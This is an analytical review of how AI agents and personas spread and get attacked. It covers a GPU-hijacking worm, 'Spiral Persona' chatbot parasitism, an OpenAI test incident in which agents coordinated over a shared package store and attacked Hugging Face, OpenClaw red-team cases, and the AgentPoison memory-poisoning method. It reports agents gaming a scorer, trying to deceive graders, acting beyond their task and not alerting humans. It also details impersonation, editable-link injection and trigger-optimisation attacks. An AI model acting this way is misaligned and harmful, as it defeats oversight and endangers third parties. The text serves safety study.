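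The way the worm spreads should allow it to do more harm to its hosts, because it no longer needs a machine that has passed it on. WannaCry, a 2017 worm, did this kind of damage, encrypting hundreds of thousands of systems within days. But copies of Guan's worm on weak machines depend on the captured GPUs. If an owner noticed that a GPU machine was slow and unplugged it, several copies would be cut off until they found another. The theory would therefore predict that the worm does less harm to GPU machines than to the rest. The experiment couldn't test this because nobody was defending the network.

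Selection also requires copies to differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates because of them. Guan and colleagues saw the worm rewrite its own code several times when an attack or installation failed, which could supply such differences if later copies inherited the changes. Without inheritance, the trade-off is only a guide to what a sensible attacker would build.

### The user as host

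Douglas's essay is mainly about chatbot personas and builds on Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), in which the host is a human user. Lopez describes people who came to believe they had "awakened" a conscious being in ChatGPT, mostly in GPT-4o, and then began to promote its interests online. She calls the chatbot characters Spiral Personas because they keep returning to a quasi-religious idea of "the Spiral".

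In the typical case, a user reports an awakening in April 2025. By May the user is posting almost nothing on Reddit but the persona's manifestos and poems, and by June the user and persona have started a project together. Many of these projects help the personas spread. Users share "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer records that let a particular persona continue in another conversation or another company's model. Some also publish manifestos in the hope that developers will train future models on them. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a similar persona.

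The effects on users varied widely. Lopez found some personas that seemed to have prevented a suicide and others that seemed to have caused one. She considers psychosis the exception and many cases fairly benign, but she judges the majority to be parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs. A user who posts manifestos out of sympathy for a being they think can suffer might not see this as harm. It could be misplaced altruism that takes time and attention the user has chosen to give.

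Lopez read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, on Reddit and a few other sites, and pieced the sequence together from what people had posted. This method misses users who keep their personas private, so it will make the personas look better at spreading than they are on average. She also lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. She had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users, so these are impressions of who posts in such forums. Lopez writes that it is still unclear exactly what she was observing.

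The posts surged at the start of April 2025, so Lopez thinks OpenAI's update of 27 March is a more likely cause than the update of 10 April, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, or the notoriously flattering version of late April. But users said the memory feature contributed, and Lopez thinks OpenAI may already have been testing it in March.

Douglas and Lopez disagree about what the parasite is. Lopez thinks it is the persona, which acts through the model. Douglas argues that it is the pattern of information that people and models copy, and that the persona is more like a symptom. If Douglas is right, it is a mistake to judge a persona by its manner. A sincerely kind persona might still belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting people, and personas that express distress might become common simply because distress makes users want to help.

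Both accounts depend on copying, which may play only a small part. Lopez reports that GPT-4o tended to produce Spiral Personas without being asked. If a model trained to please its users gives similar answers to many people with similar interests, its training will produce similar personas across the internet without any copying. Data on new cases before and after OpenAI retired GPT-4o would help test this explanation. A steep fall would suggest that the model was producing the personas, since a pattern that could spread by itself should have continued in other models.

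Douglas makes the idea testable by predicting how a persona's harmfulness will depend on the way it spreads. Personas in long private relationships should become milder. Those that recruit users as evangelists can do more harm and still spread, and those that spread by getting into training data can do the most, since the user only has to upload the text. (Douglas concedes that a user's public breakdown could help a persona spread by attracting attention.) Where AIs pass a pattern directly to each other, selection would no longer protect humans at all. By late 2026 there should be distinct strains, each suited to one route. If the personas still look alike by then, Douglas would count that as evidence against strong selection, although a small population that has been through few generations may not have had time to diverge.

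### When a population of agents grows

Selection determines which copies do better, but the whole population may still shrink. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask under what conditions a group of agents that breaks into computers to start more agents would grow. Their question came partly from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents used a shared message board to coordinate attacks.

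In their model, $N$ is the number of active agents, and each round of attempts takes a time $\tau$. If the agents work alone, each succeeds with probability $q$, and a success adds $\kappa$ new agents on average. Over the same time the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members, for example because defenders shut them down. This gives

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

The population grows if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if $q$ is smaller. This threshold doesn't depend on the population's size, because doubling the number of agents doubles both the gains and the losses.

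If the agents collaborate on a single attempt, the chance of success $p(N)$ depends on how many there are. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through possible steps, in which a larger group can explore more, and arrive at

$$p(N) = 1-(1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate of a tested group of size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ measures how much extra agents help. Replacing $q$ with $p(N)$ in the growth equation produces a critical size:

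$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Smaller populations die out and larger ones grow, even though no individual agent has improved. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to break even. With $\beta$ at 0.035, it would reach 20% at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any group size. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how well the group attacks at each stage.

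The figure of 463 is an illustration, not an estimate. The only assumption with any direct support is that larger groups do better, and that evidence comes from related tasks. OpenAI published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark that involves writing working exploits for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results and got values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold ranges from about 90 to 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three data points, as Crawley and Tanaka note, and many other curves would pass through them.

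Nobody has measured $\kappa$ or $\mu$ for such a population, or how success at adding agents changes with group size. The model also assumes that useful work grows steadily with group size. In a variant where useful work levels off because communication becomes a bottleneck, a threshold exists only if $\beta$ is above about 0.026, and the lowest fitted value is just below that.

The most important assumption is that each success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, as if breaking through a single barrier let every member start a copy. If each success added a fixed number instead, losses would catch up with gains as the population grew, preventing runaway growth.

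Guan's worm is the closest thing to a test of this. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly constant rate at first, then more slowly, whereas growth in proportion to the population would have sped up. The lack of acceleration may only reflect the size of the network, since 33 machines leave little room for it and the worm infects the easy targets first. The experiment also had no defenders to remove infected machines. Without losses, the model predicts that a population of any size will grow, so the worm's success doesn't show whether a threshold exists.

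## OpenAI's test agents and their shared message board

The incident behind Crawley and Tanaka's question began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to write a working exploit. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to write to each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private data on its production systems.

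Nobody had hijacked OpenAI's test agents or told them to attack anyone. The posts on Moltbook couldn't show whether agents turn to exploitation by themselves while pursuing a task. For the test agents, investigators had the instructions, messages and chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed these records as outsiders and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

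### Two boards in one store

The agents all installed software from the same package store, Artifactory. According to OpenAI, the first message board grew out of a training run on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

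A team at OpenAI noticed the messages in late May. In late June, security staff traced an alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its security tests on 7 July.

The agents depended on the store, but this did not lead them to use it sparingly. Each agent probably added only a little to the load, so it would have gained almost nothing by using the store less.

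By the evening of 8 July, agents were using a new board, on which they wrote their messages as folder names. The agent that started it, PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

OpenAI had started the agents as separate runs, each with its own task and its own score, so they had no assigned reason to help each other. An early press account, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), incorrectly described them as copies that the model had made of itself to work on a problem.

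### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the flaw the agent is supposed to use. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but an agent stuck on one of those has the same reason to look for help.

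OpenAI also set different limits on how much reasoning text the agents could produce, some far higher than its customers get. Agents with higher limits were more likely to use the board. They had more time to come across it, and a stuck agent may also try increasingly unorthodox methods as it goes on. The figures don't separate these two effects.

Thousands of agents were running in parallel, so a request for help could get an answer within minutes. All of them could write to the store, but the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the 1,200 were stuck and had time left, and other agents might have behaved differently.

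Training had also prepared the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, but in rare cases agents had used improvised channels during training and been reinforced for it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since removed the package store from these test environments and plans to train its models to resist manipulation over unverified channels.

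The stuck agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. Because they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work, they put much of their joint effort into deceiving it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

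### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company agreed to seven questions and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation therefore did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI responded, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Patel divides the story into three successive agent "civilizations" and points out that the outside investigation covered only the second. He finds the third, which broke into OpenAI itself, more worrying.

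OpenAI had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they mark. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the other excerpts are paraphrased. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting the report.

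A more serious problem is that an AI did most of the reading. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

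The message counts come mostly from matching patterns in the board's text, so they are more reliable than the stories about individual agents. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out most of those stories, and the investigators couldn't always read enough of a transcript to check them.

### A successor, assignments and vetoes

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's notes. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the end of the name) and had a much larger budget left. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects.

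PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that led back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half. Axios describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss", which overstates PHASEONE[big]'s control. Most assignments came from other agents, and nothing suggests that PHASEONE[big] could enforce the ones it sent.

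The agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with each other. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a resource its "owner". In one team, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

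The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD.

They also did little for outsiders. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another agent, 38148C, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But 38148C was apparently the same agent that found the exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them to the board.

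Most agents seem to have joined the attack because they expected to benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the scorer was the main motive. Either way, an agent could expect to use whatever the others found.

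### Recruits with little left to lose

In some of the agents' experiments, the agent that ran the experiment risked failing its own task and often couldn't use the result. PHASEONE[big] assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers among agents with little budget left. Recruiters also appealed to agents that considered themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen their answers by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The term was the agents' own and is unrelated to memory poisoning.

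There is good evidence that the agents were cooperating. Choosing recruits that were about to stop anyway limited the group's losses. Some recruits wrote that the experiment would do nothing for them but would help their peers, and one called this altruistic. The group also showed some concern for its volunteers. When one agent went silent after a test that another had urged it to try, others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

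Some recruiters applied pressure. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A weighed a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, then decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Another recruit had to accept "permadeath" before it was allowed to start.

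EARLY[big] is harder to defend because it still had a very large budget. It considered whether ending its run would forfeit its chance. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The argument that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose was wrong. No scorer was reading the transcripts, so such an agent could have passed by giving the answer it had already seen. The argument was also weak on the agents' own assumptions, because the project was partly meant to rescue poisoned agents, and a recruit with plenty of budget left was giving up its chance to benefit. PHASEONE[big] kept working even though it was also poisoned.

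The recruiters seem to have believed what they told the recruits. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and their false belief about the scorer came from the same published paper on ExploitGym, so a recruit was unlikely to spot the mistake.

Agents could refuse to take part in what others were doing. Agent 49903 had proposed a type of experiment that other agents could learn from but the one running it could not, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. When its own turn came, 49903 withdrew minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. Another agent recognised the activity against Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Wijk and colleagues describe no retaliation against either agent.

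However, over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined the attack, though many acknowledged that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Recruiters and recruits mostly cooperated, though some agents gave up far more than others. The relationship wasn't parasitic, because a recruiter needed each recruit only once. It came closest to exploitation when the other agents pressed EARLY[big], on a false premise, to give up a long run. The agents mainly exploited Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the computing and got corrupted tests in return.

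Wijk and colleagues suggest that some recruits may have taken assignments from the board as instructions. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective". An OpenAI researcher told the team that training agents to collaborate could explain this. If recruits did treat assignments as instructions, a recruiter's message worked much like a prompt injection, though the recruiter probably didn't think of it as one.

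In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to accounts that say, in Patel's phrase, that the agents "sacrificed themselves", because such accounts make the agents sound human. The agents used the word "sacrifice" themselves, but a model trained on human writing would probably use it anyway. A recruit gave up some computing time and a chance at a score.

### Signing messages

Names on the board were only text, so any agent could post under any name. The same weakness lets a person pose as an agent's owner. One agent lost part of its memory when the system reset its workspace, and then found its own messages on the board but didn't remember writing them.

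On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and set off an action by mistake. A different agent warned that someone might do this deliberately. To prevent this, the agents signed their messages cryptographically. An agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone can use the published key to check that the signature matches. If someone alters the message or signs it with a different key, the check fails.

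The first key appeared at 07:33, and within two and a half hours 19 agents had published one. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from the agent that had started the practice. One agent planned to sign only high-stakes messages, such as permission to act.

The scheme could prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder was. A name went to the first key that claimed it, so an impostor that published a key before the real agent did could have taken the agent's name. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer is right or has the authority to give an order.

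Signing also works only if the recipient checks the signature. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that considered whether to verify a signature, noted that the message appeared to come from an agent called FreshX, and ran the script without checking. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorization. When the recipient doesn't check, signing can make things worse, because a forged signature makes a false message look more trustworthy than an unsigned one. It's unclear how often agents skipped the check, though the investigators also found agents that did it.

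The practice continued after the first agents' runs had ended, because the store kept their messages. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board, learned from those messages to sign their own, and posted many more.

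## An agent's rulebook that a stranger could edit

In February 2026, an agent called Ash took its rules from a page that others could write to, as agents on OpenAI's board later did. The person behind the page kept editing it after Ash had agreed to follow it.

Ash was one of six OpenClaw agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a Discord server. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used a second server. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted freely with the agents, and many tried to break them.

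The setup was laxer than OpenClaw's developers recommend. They don't intend several people to share an agent, and they advise against letting untrusted people reach one through a channel like Discord. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice, and they also removed the default limits on tools. An owner who followed the advice would prevent most of the attacks below, though strangers could still email the agent.

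### The constitution and its holidays

Negev Taglicht, one of the researchers, had no authority over Ash but proposed that the two of them write a constitution, a set of rules for how Ash should manage the Discord server. They kept the text in a GitHub Gist, a web page that its creator can change at any time, and Ash saved the link in its memory file.

Taglicht then added "holidays" to the page, days on which Ash had to behave in a particular way. On the Agents' Security Test Day, it had to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another, it had to address certain users in pirate jargon or in the style of a film trailer. On a third, agents could talk only to humans and humans only to agents, and Ash could send professional emails on request without asking permission. Shapira and colleagues think the instructions looked less suspicious as holidays than they would have as plain rules.

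After editing the constitution, Taglicht had to remind Ash to read it and act on it, and Ash refused about half the time. When Ash refused, Taglicht reworded the constitution, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The first version of the paper stated that Ash "readily complied". On the Security Test Day, Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux or any other agent shut down.

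Taglicht also added a table of banned members, with alleged offences such as violence or violating someone's privacy, and asked Ash, as the server's owner, to enforce the bans. Ash removed several people, including Shapira. In an earlier test, a researcher had pressed Ash to leave the server, and Ash's real owner had told it "This is your server" and that it should kick out whoever wanted it gone. That exchange may have made Ash more likely to act as owner when Taglicht asked, if a trace of it survived in Ash's memory.

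When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained what the rules meant. The page contained no instruction to share the link, so it wasn't a self-propagating prompt, and nobody on Discord had told Ash to share it either. One of the agents was Jarvis, which now had a link to a text that Taglicht could rewrite. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they don't report that Jarvis saved the link or followed the rules.

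It is hard to tell how much the constitution itself contributed, because the case includes no comparison in which someone asked Ash for the same things without one. Ash may have complied partly because the person kept asking.

### How a link differs from a sentence

If Taglicht had persuaded Ash to save the sentence "On Security Test Day, make other agents shut down", the owner could have found it by reading the memory file, and Taglicht would have had to persuade Ash again to save each new instruction. With the link, Ash had to save only the link, once, while the page was still harmless. After that, every edit to the page changed Ash's instructions, while the memory file stayed the same.

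Checking what an agent writes to its memory, the obvious precaution, does not catch this. Such checks are already laborious. According to Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an interactive record from the same project, Ash, Doug and Mira made 707 edits to their text files in 22 days, 71 of them to MEMORY.md. An owner who reviewed every edit, about 32 a day, would still not have seen a holiday being added, because that happened on GitHub. An attacker can also restore the harmless version once the agent has acted. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a Gist, but an investigator would have to suspect the page before looking there, and another website might keep none.

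The link also made refusals cheap for the attacker. Suppose each new wording has an independent one-half chance of working. The chance that at least one of $n$ wordings works is then

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is about 97% for five attempts. Taglicht's real chances were probably better, since the refusals showed what to change.

Ash's memory file contained only a correct statement of where to find the constitution. The weakness was that this location was a page outside Ash's workspace that someone else controlled. Because the hostile text was on that page and not in the memory file, this was not quite memory poisoning in the usual sense. Agents on Moltbook also fetched changing text from strangers, but they fetched it as forum posts, while Ash read the Gist as its own rules, which it had helped to write.

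Shapira and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue on the project's website that no improvement in the model will stop an agent from trusting a document at an address that a user controls. Ash refused about half the time after reading the page, and a better model might refuse more often. But no model can tell from a link alone that the page has changed. To detect that, the agent would need a copy of the version it agreed to.

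### A familiar name in a new channel

In another attack, which used no document, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with the researcher any further and referred them to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord users have a permanent ID that stays the same when they change their display name, so Ash recognized the researcher and refused.

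The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, so its suspicions didn't carry over. It judged by the name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the researcher as Chris. The researcher's permanent ID hadn't changed, but Ash apparently had no record of Chris's real ID to compare it with.

From then on, Ash followed the researcher's orders. It began preparing to shut down its system, deleted the contents of the files holding its memory, persona and tool settings, took a new name and gave the researcher administrative access. The project's record of memory edits shows two complete rewrites of MEMORY.md during the attack, ten minutes apart. After the second, the agent was still called "Amber" and the attacker still controlled the text. Ash got its name back in a separate recovery session, but Agents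 of Chaos found no rewrite of MEMORY.md there, so the name alone is poor evidence that the memory was clean.

Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded by changing channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would probably have stopped this attack. That would help less with an agent that also takes orders by email or on other services, where it may have no reliable ID to check.

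About nine days later, the method still worked. Shapira posed as Chris and told Ash of an emergency in which "Haman Harasha", the name of the villain in the Book of Esther, was threatening Chris and all Jews. She asked Ash to tell everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others, and within minutes several colleagues were asking her about the message. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. An attacker who deceives one agent can reach people who trust that agent and have never dealt with the attacker.

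### What the owners paid

Some non-owners used the agents without trying to take them over. The agents Mira and Doug listed directories, created files, moved data and looked things up for people unconnected to their owner, as long as the requests didn't seem openly harmful. Each task used the owner's tokens and brought no benefit in return. A person who came back every day for free work would be a parasite by the definition used here, though the researchers were only testing whether the agents would agree.

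Shapira and colleagues also tried to trap agents in loops. In the first attempt, someone asked Ash to keep checking its files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped. In the second attempt, each check Ash made was designed to change the file it checked. Ash passed the job to two background programs with no end condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, but it left the programs running and offered to build a larger version.

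In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began to publish its source code to compare itself with the copy, and took about six minutes to work out the mistake. The fourth attempt came closest to a true loop. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a further question. They did this for about an hour, designing a protocol for coordinating agents in the process, then stopped the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going.

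In the first version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange in the fourth attempt lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In the revised version, they give the duration as an hour. The 60,000 tokens were a modest amount, since a single heartbeat with a full conversation history can use more. The background programs had a more lasting effect, because they kept running after the conversation that started them had ended. Nobody gained from any of this, so a person who started such a loop on purpose would be adversarial but not parasitic.

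Shapira asked the agents Doug and Mira, separately, to remember all their conversations with her. Each started a file about her and added to it after every exchange. The owner, Andy, saw storage use rise. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working properly, which the paper calls a denial-of-service state.

The memory files probably had little to do with the failure. Ten attachments total about 100 MB, half a percent of an agent's storage, and notes on a conversation take up far less. The attachments would presumably have caused trouble for any mail server with the same limit, with or without an agent. Shapira and colleagues' main complaint is that the agents built up this burden without telling their owner. But according to the label on a chat log from 4 February, Doug identified the attachments as a way to cause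 a denial of service, so at least one agent may have noticed the problem.

### Attacks that failed

Ash resisted some attacks completely. One researcher asked it to publish an urgent "system broadcast" on Moltbook, with part of the text encoded. The encoded part told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address and to spread a false report that the server was about to be wiped. The researcher claimed to be authorised to test the system's security. Ash decoded the text, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused to post the broadcast.

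The researcher then put similar instructions in a picture of a note on a corkboard, typed commands that claimed to switch off the safety settings, and wrapped requests in tags meant to look official. Ash refused all of these too, more than 14 variations in total, and said that fake authority tags "don't grant authority". According to the logs, these refusals happened on 10 February, the day before Ash followed the constitution.

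Doug and Mira resisted an attack partly by sharing information. Shapira had asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. Andy later reminded both agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was using the same approach on both of them, starting with a conversation about research, then asking for a list of files, then asking them to move one. Mira agreed that it had missed the pattern and said it would refuse Shapira's file requests from then on.

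Doug warned Mira without being told to, and the warning contained information Mira did not have. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a later session, despite having said it had learned a lesson. The warning was also narrow. During the storage test, apparently the following day, both agents were keeping growing files for the person they had just discussed, although she may have asked for those files before the warning.

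On the day of the warning, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rejected the email and congratulated each other on Discord. To make sure, they asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy and accepted the answer, though an impostor would have given the same one. The agents were right to refuse orders from an unknown address, but their agreement added little evidence because both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other proof of identity the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had trouble convincing them.

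### What made the difference

Most of the requests the agents refused were attacks with established names. Ash called the corkboard picture a "jailbreak", and it refused to forge the sender's address on an email because that is email spoofing. Developers presumably train models on many such examples. The successful attacks often got a similar result through a request that looked like routine work. Jarvis refused to give out a social security number contained in an email but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger complained about its faulty mail system and a looming deadline. The constitution fits this pattern, since writing rules, saving a link and reading a page are all ordinary tasks for an agent.

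An agent's ability to recognise an attack can't be the whole explanation. In the impersonation test, Ash had already recognised the requests as suspicious and complied only when they seemed to come from its owner. A claim of authority alone wasn't enough, because the broadcast attack was full of such claims and failed. The difference may be where the claim appeared. Anyone can type an official-looking tag into a message, but Discord itself displays the sender's name, so the false name appeared where the real owner's would.

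Persistence doesn't explain the difference either. More than 14 variations of the broadcast attack failed, while the constitution succeeded after an unknown number of rewordings. The broadcast variations mostly changed how a request was presented after Ash had already understood it, whereas Taglicht changed the constitution's instructions in response to Ash's objections.

The choice of model explains even less. Doug and Mira ran on the same model but responded differently to the same file request. Mira said it had given more weight to the research context, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, had the most serious takeovers, but researchers also tested it the most, in eight of the sixteen published cases. Shapira and colleagues don't report anyone trying the constitution on Doug or Mira.

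These explanations come from comparing a handful of conversations that differed in many ways at once. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to measure how often agents fail. They argue that a single counterexample is enough, and their method works for that purpose. The constitution case proves that an agent can save a harmless link and later obey hostile text behind it. It can't show how many agents would do so, whether Claude would resist better than Kimi, or how much a given precaution would help. Shapira and colleagues give no count of attempts for "about half the time", and they didn't record every failed attack.

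The tests on Ash weren't independent either, because Ash carried its memory from one test to the next, along with whatever the previous researcher had done to it. The impersonation and constitution attacks took place within about a day of each other, so one may have made the other easier.

Ash's resistance to the broadcast doesn't show that every wording would have failed. The impersonation attack also looked like a failure until someone opened a new channel. The cases are more useful than ordinary anecdotes because Shapira and colleagues published chat logs and session records with them, so readers can dispute particular claims. Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* collects corrections found by checking the paper against those logs.

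*AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a more systematic way to test agents of this type. It automatically generates tasks, attacks and working environments, and tests separately whether outside content can corrupt an agent's stored state and whether a corrupted state leads to harm in a later task. This could show how often each happens, which the case studies do not, and at which stage a defence helps. But these tests could miss an attack that uses an editable link. When Ash saved the link, the hostile text did not exist yet, so a check of its memory would have found nothing wrong. To catch this attack, a test would have to change the page between the two stages.

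## Poisoning a shared memory through ordinary queries

The researchers who attacked Ash had to persuade one agent at a time in conversation. An attacker can reach many more people through an agent that keeps a single memory for all its users. A hospital might run such an agent for its staff, because how it answered one doctor's question often helps it answer the next doctor's.

These agents usually store each past request with the reasoning or code they used to handle it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the records of the most similar past requests and shows them to the model as worked examples. Language models readily imitate examples in their context, so good records improve the agent's work. A bad record can lead to a wrong action even if it contains no command, and the person who gets the wrong answer never sees the conversation that produced the record.

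### A trigger that retrieves its own records

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early attack on this kind of memory, assumes that the attacker can write to the store. That is possible if an outside company hosts the store or if it draws on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A trigger phrase in a later request retrieves the planted records and leads to a harmful action. Torra and Bras-Amorós restate the formal model of this attack.

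The attack exploits the way the software measures similarity. It turns the new request $q$ and each stored request $k$ into embeddings, $E(q)$ and $E(k)$, and compares their directions:

$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two point the same way and lower the more they diverge.

Adding a phrase to a request moves its embedding. Chen and colleagues search for a trigger $x_t$ that moves every request to nearly the same place, far from where ordinary requests lie. They look for the phrase that minimises $L_{\text{uni}}+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}$, where

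$$L_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x_t)-c_n\rVert$$

$$L_{\text{cpt}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x_t)-\bar{E}(x_t)\rVert$$

Here $Q$ is a sample of ordinary requests, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clusters of stored requests, and $\bar{E}(x_t)$ is the average embedding of the requests with the trigger added. The first quantity falls as triggered requests move away from ordinary ones, and the second falls as triggered requests move closer to each other. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The trigger must also read naturally enough and make the harmful action likely enough.

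The planted records also contain the trigger, so they lie in the same remote spot as triggered requests. Few other records are near that spot, whereas ordinary requests land among legitimate records.

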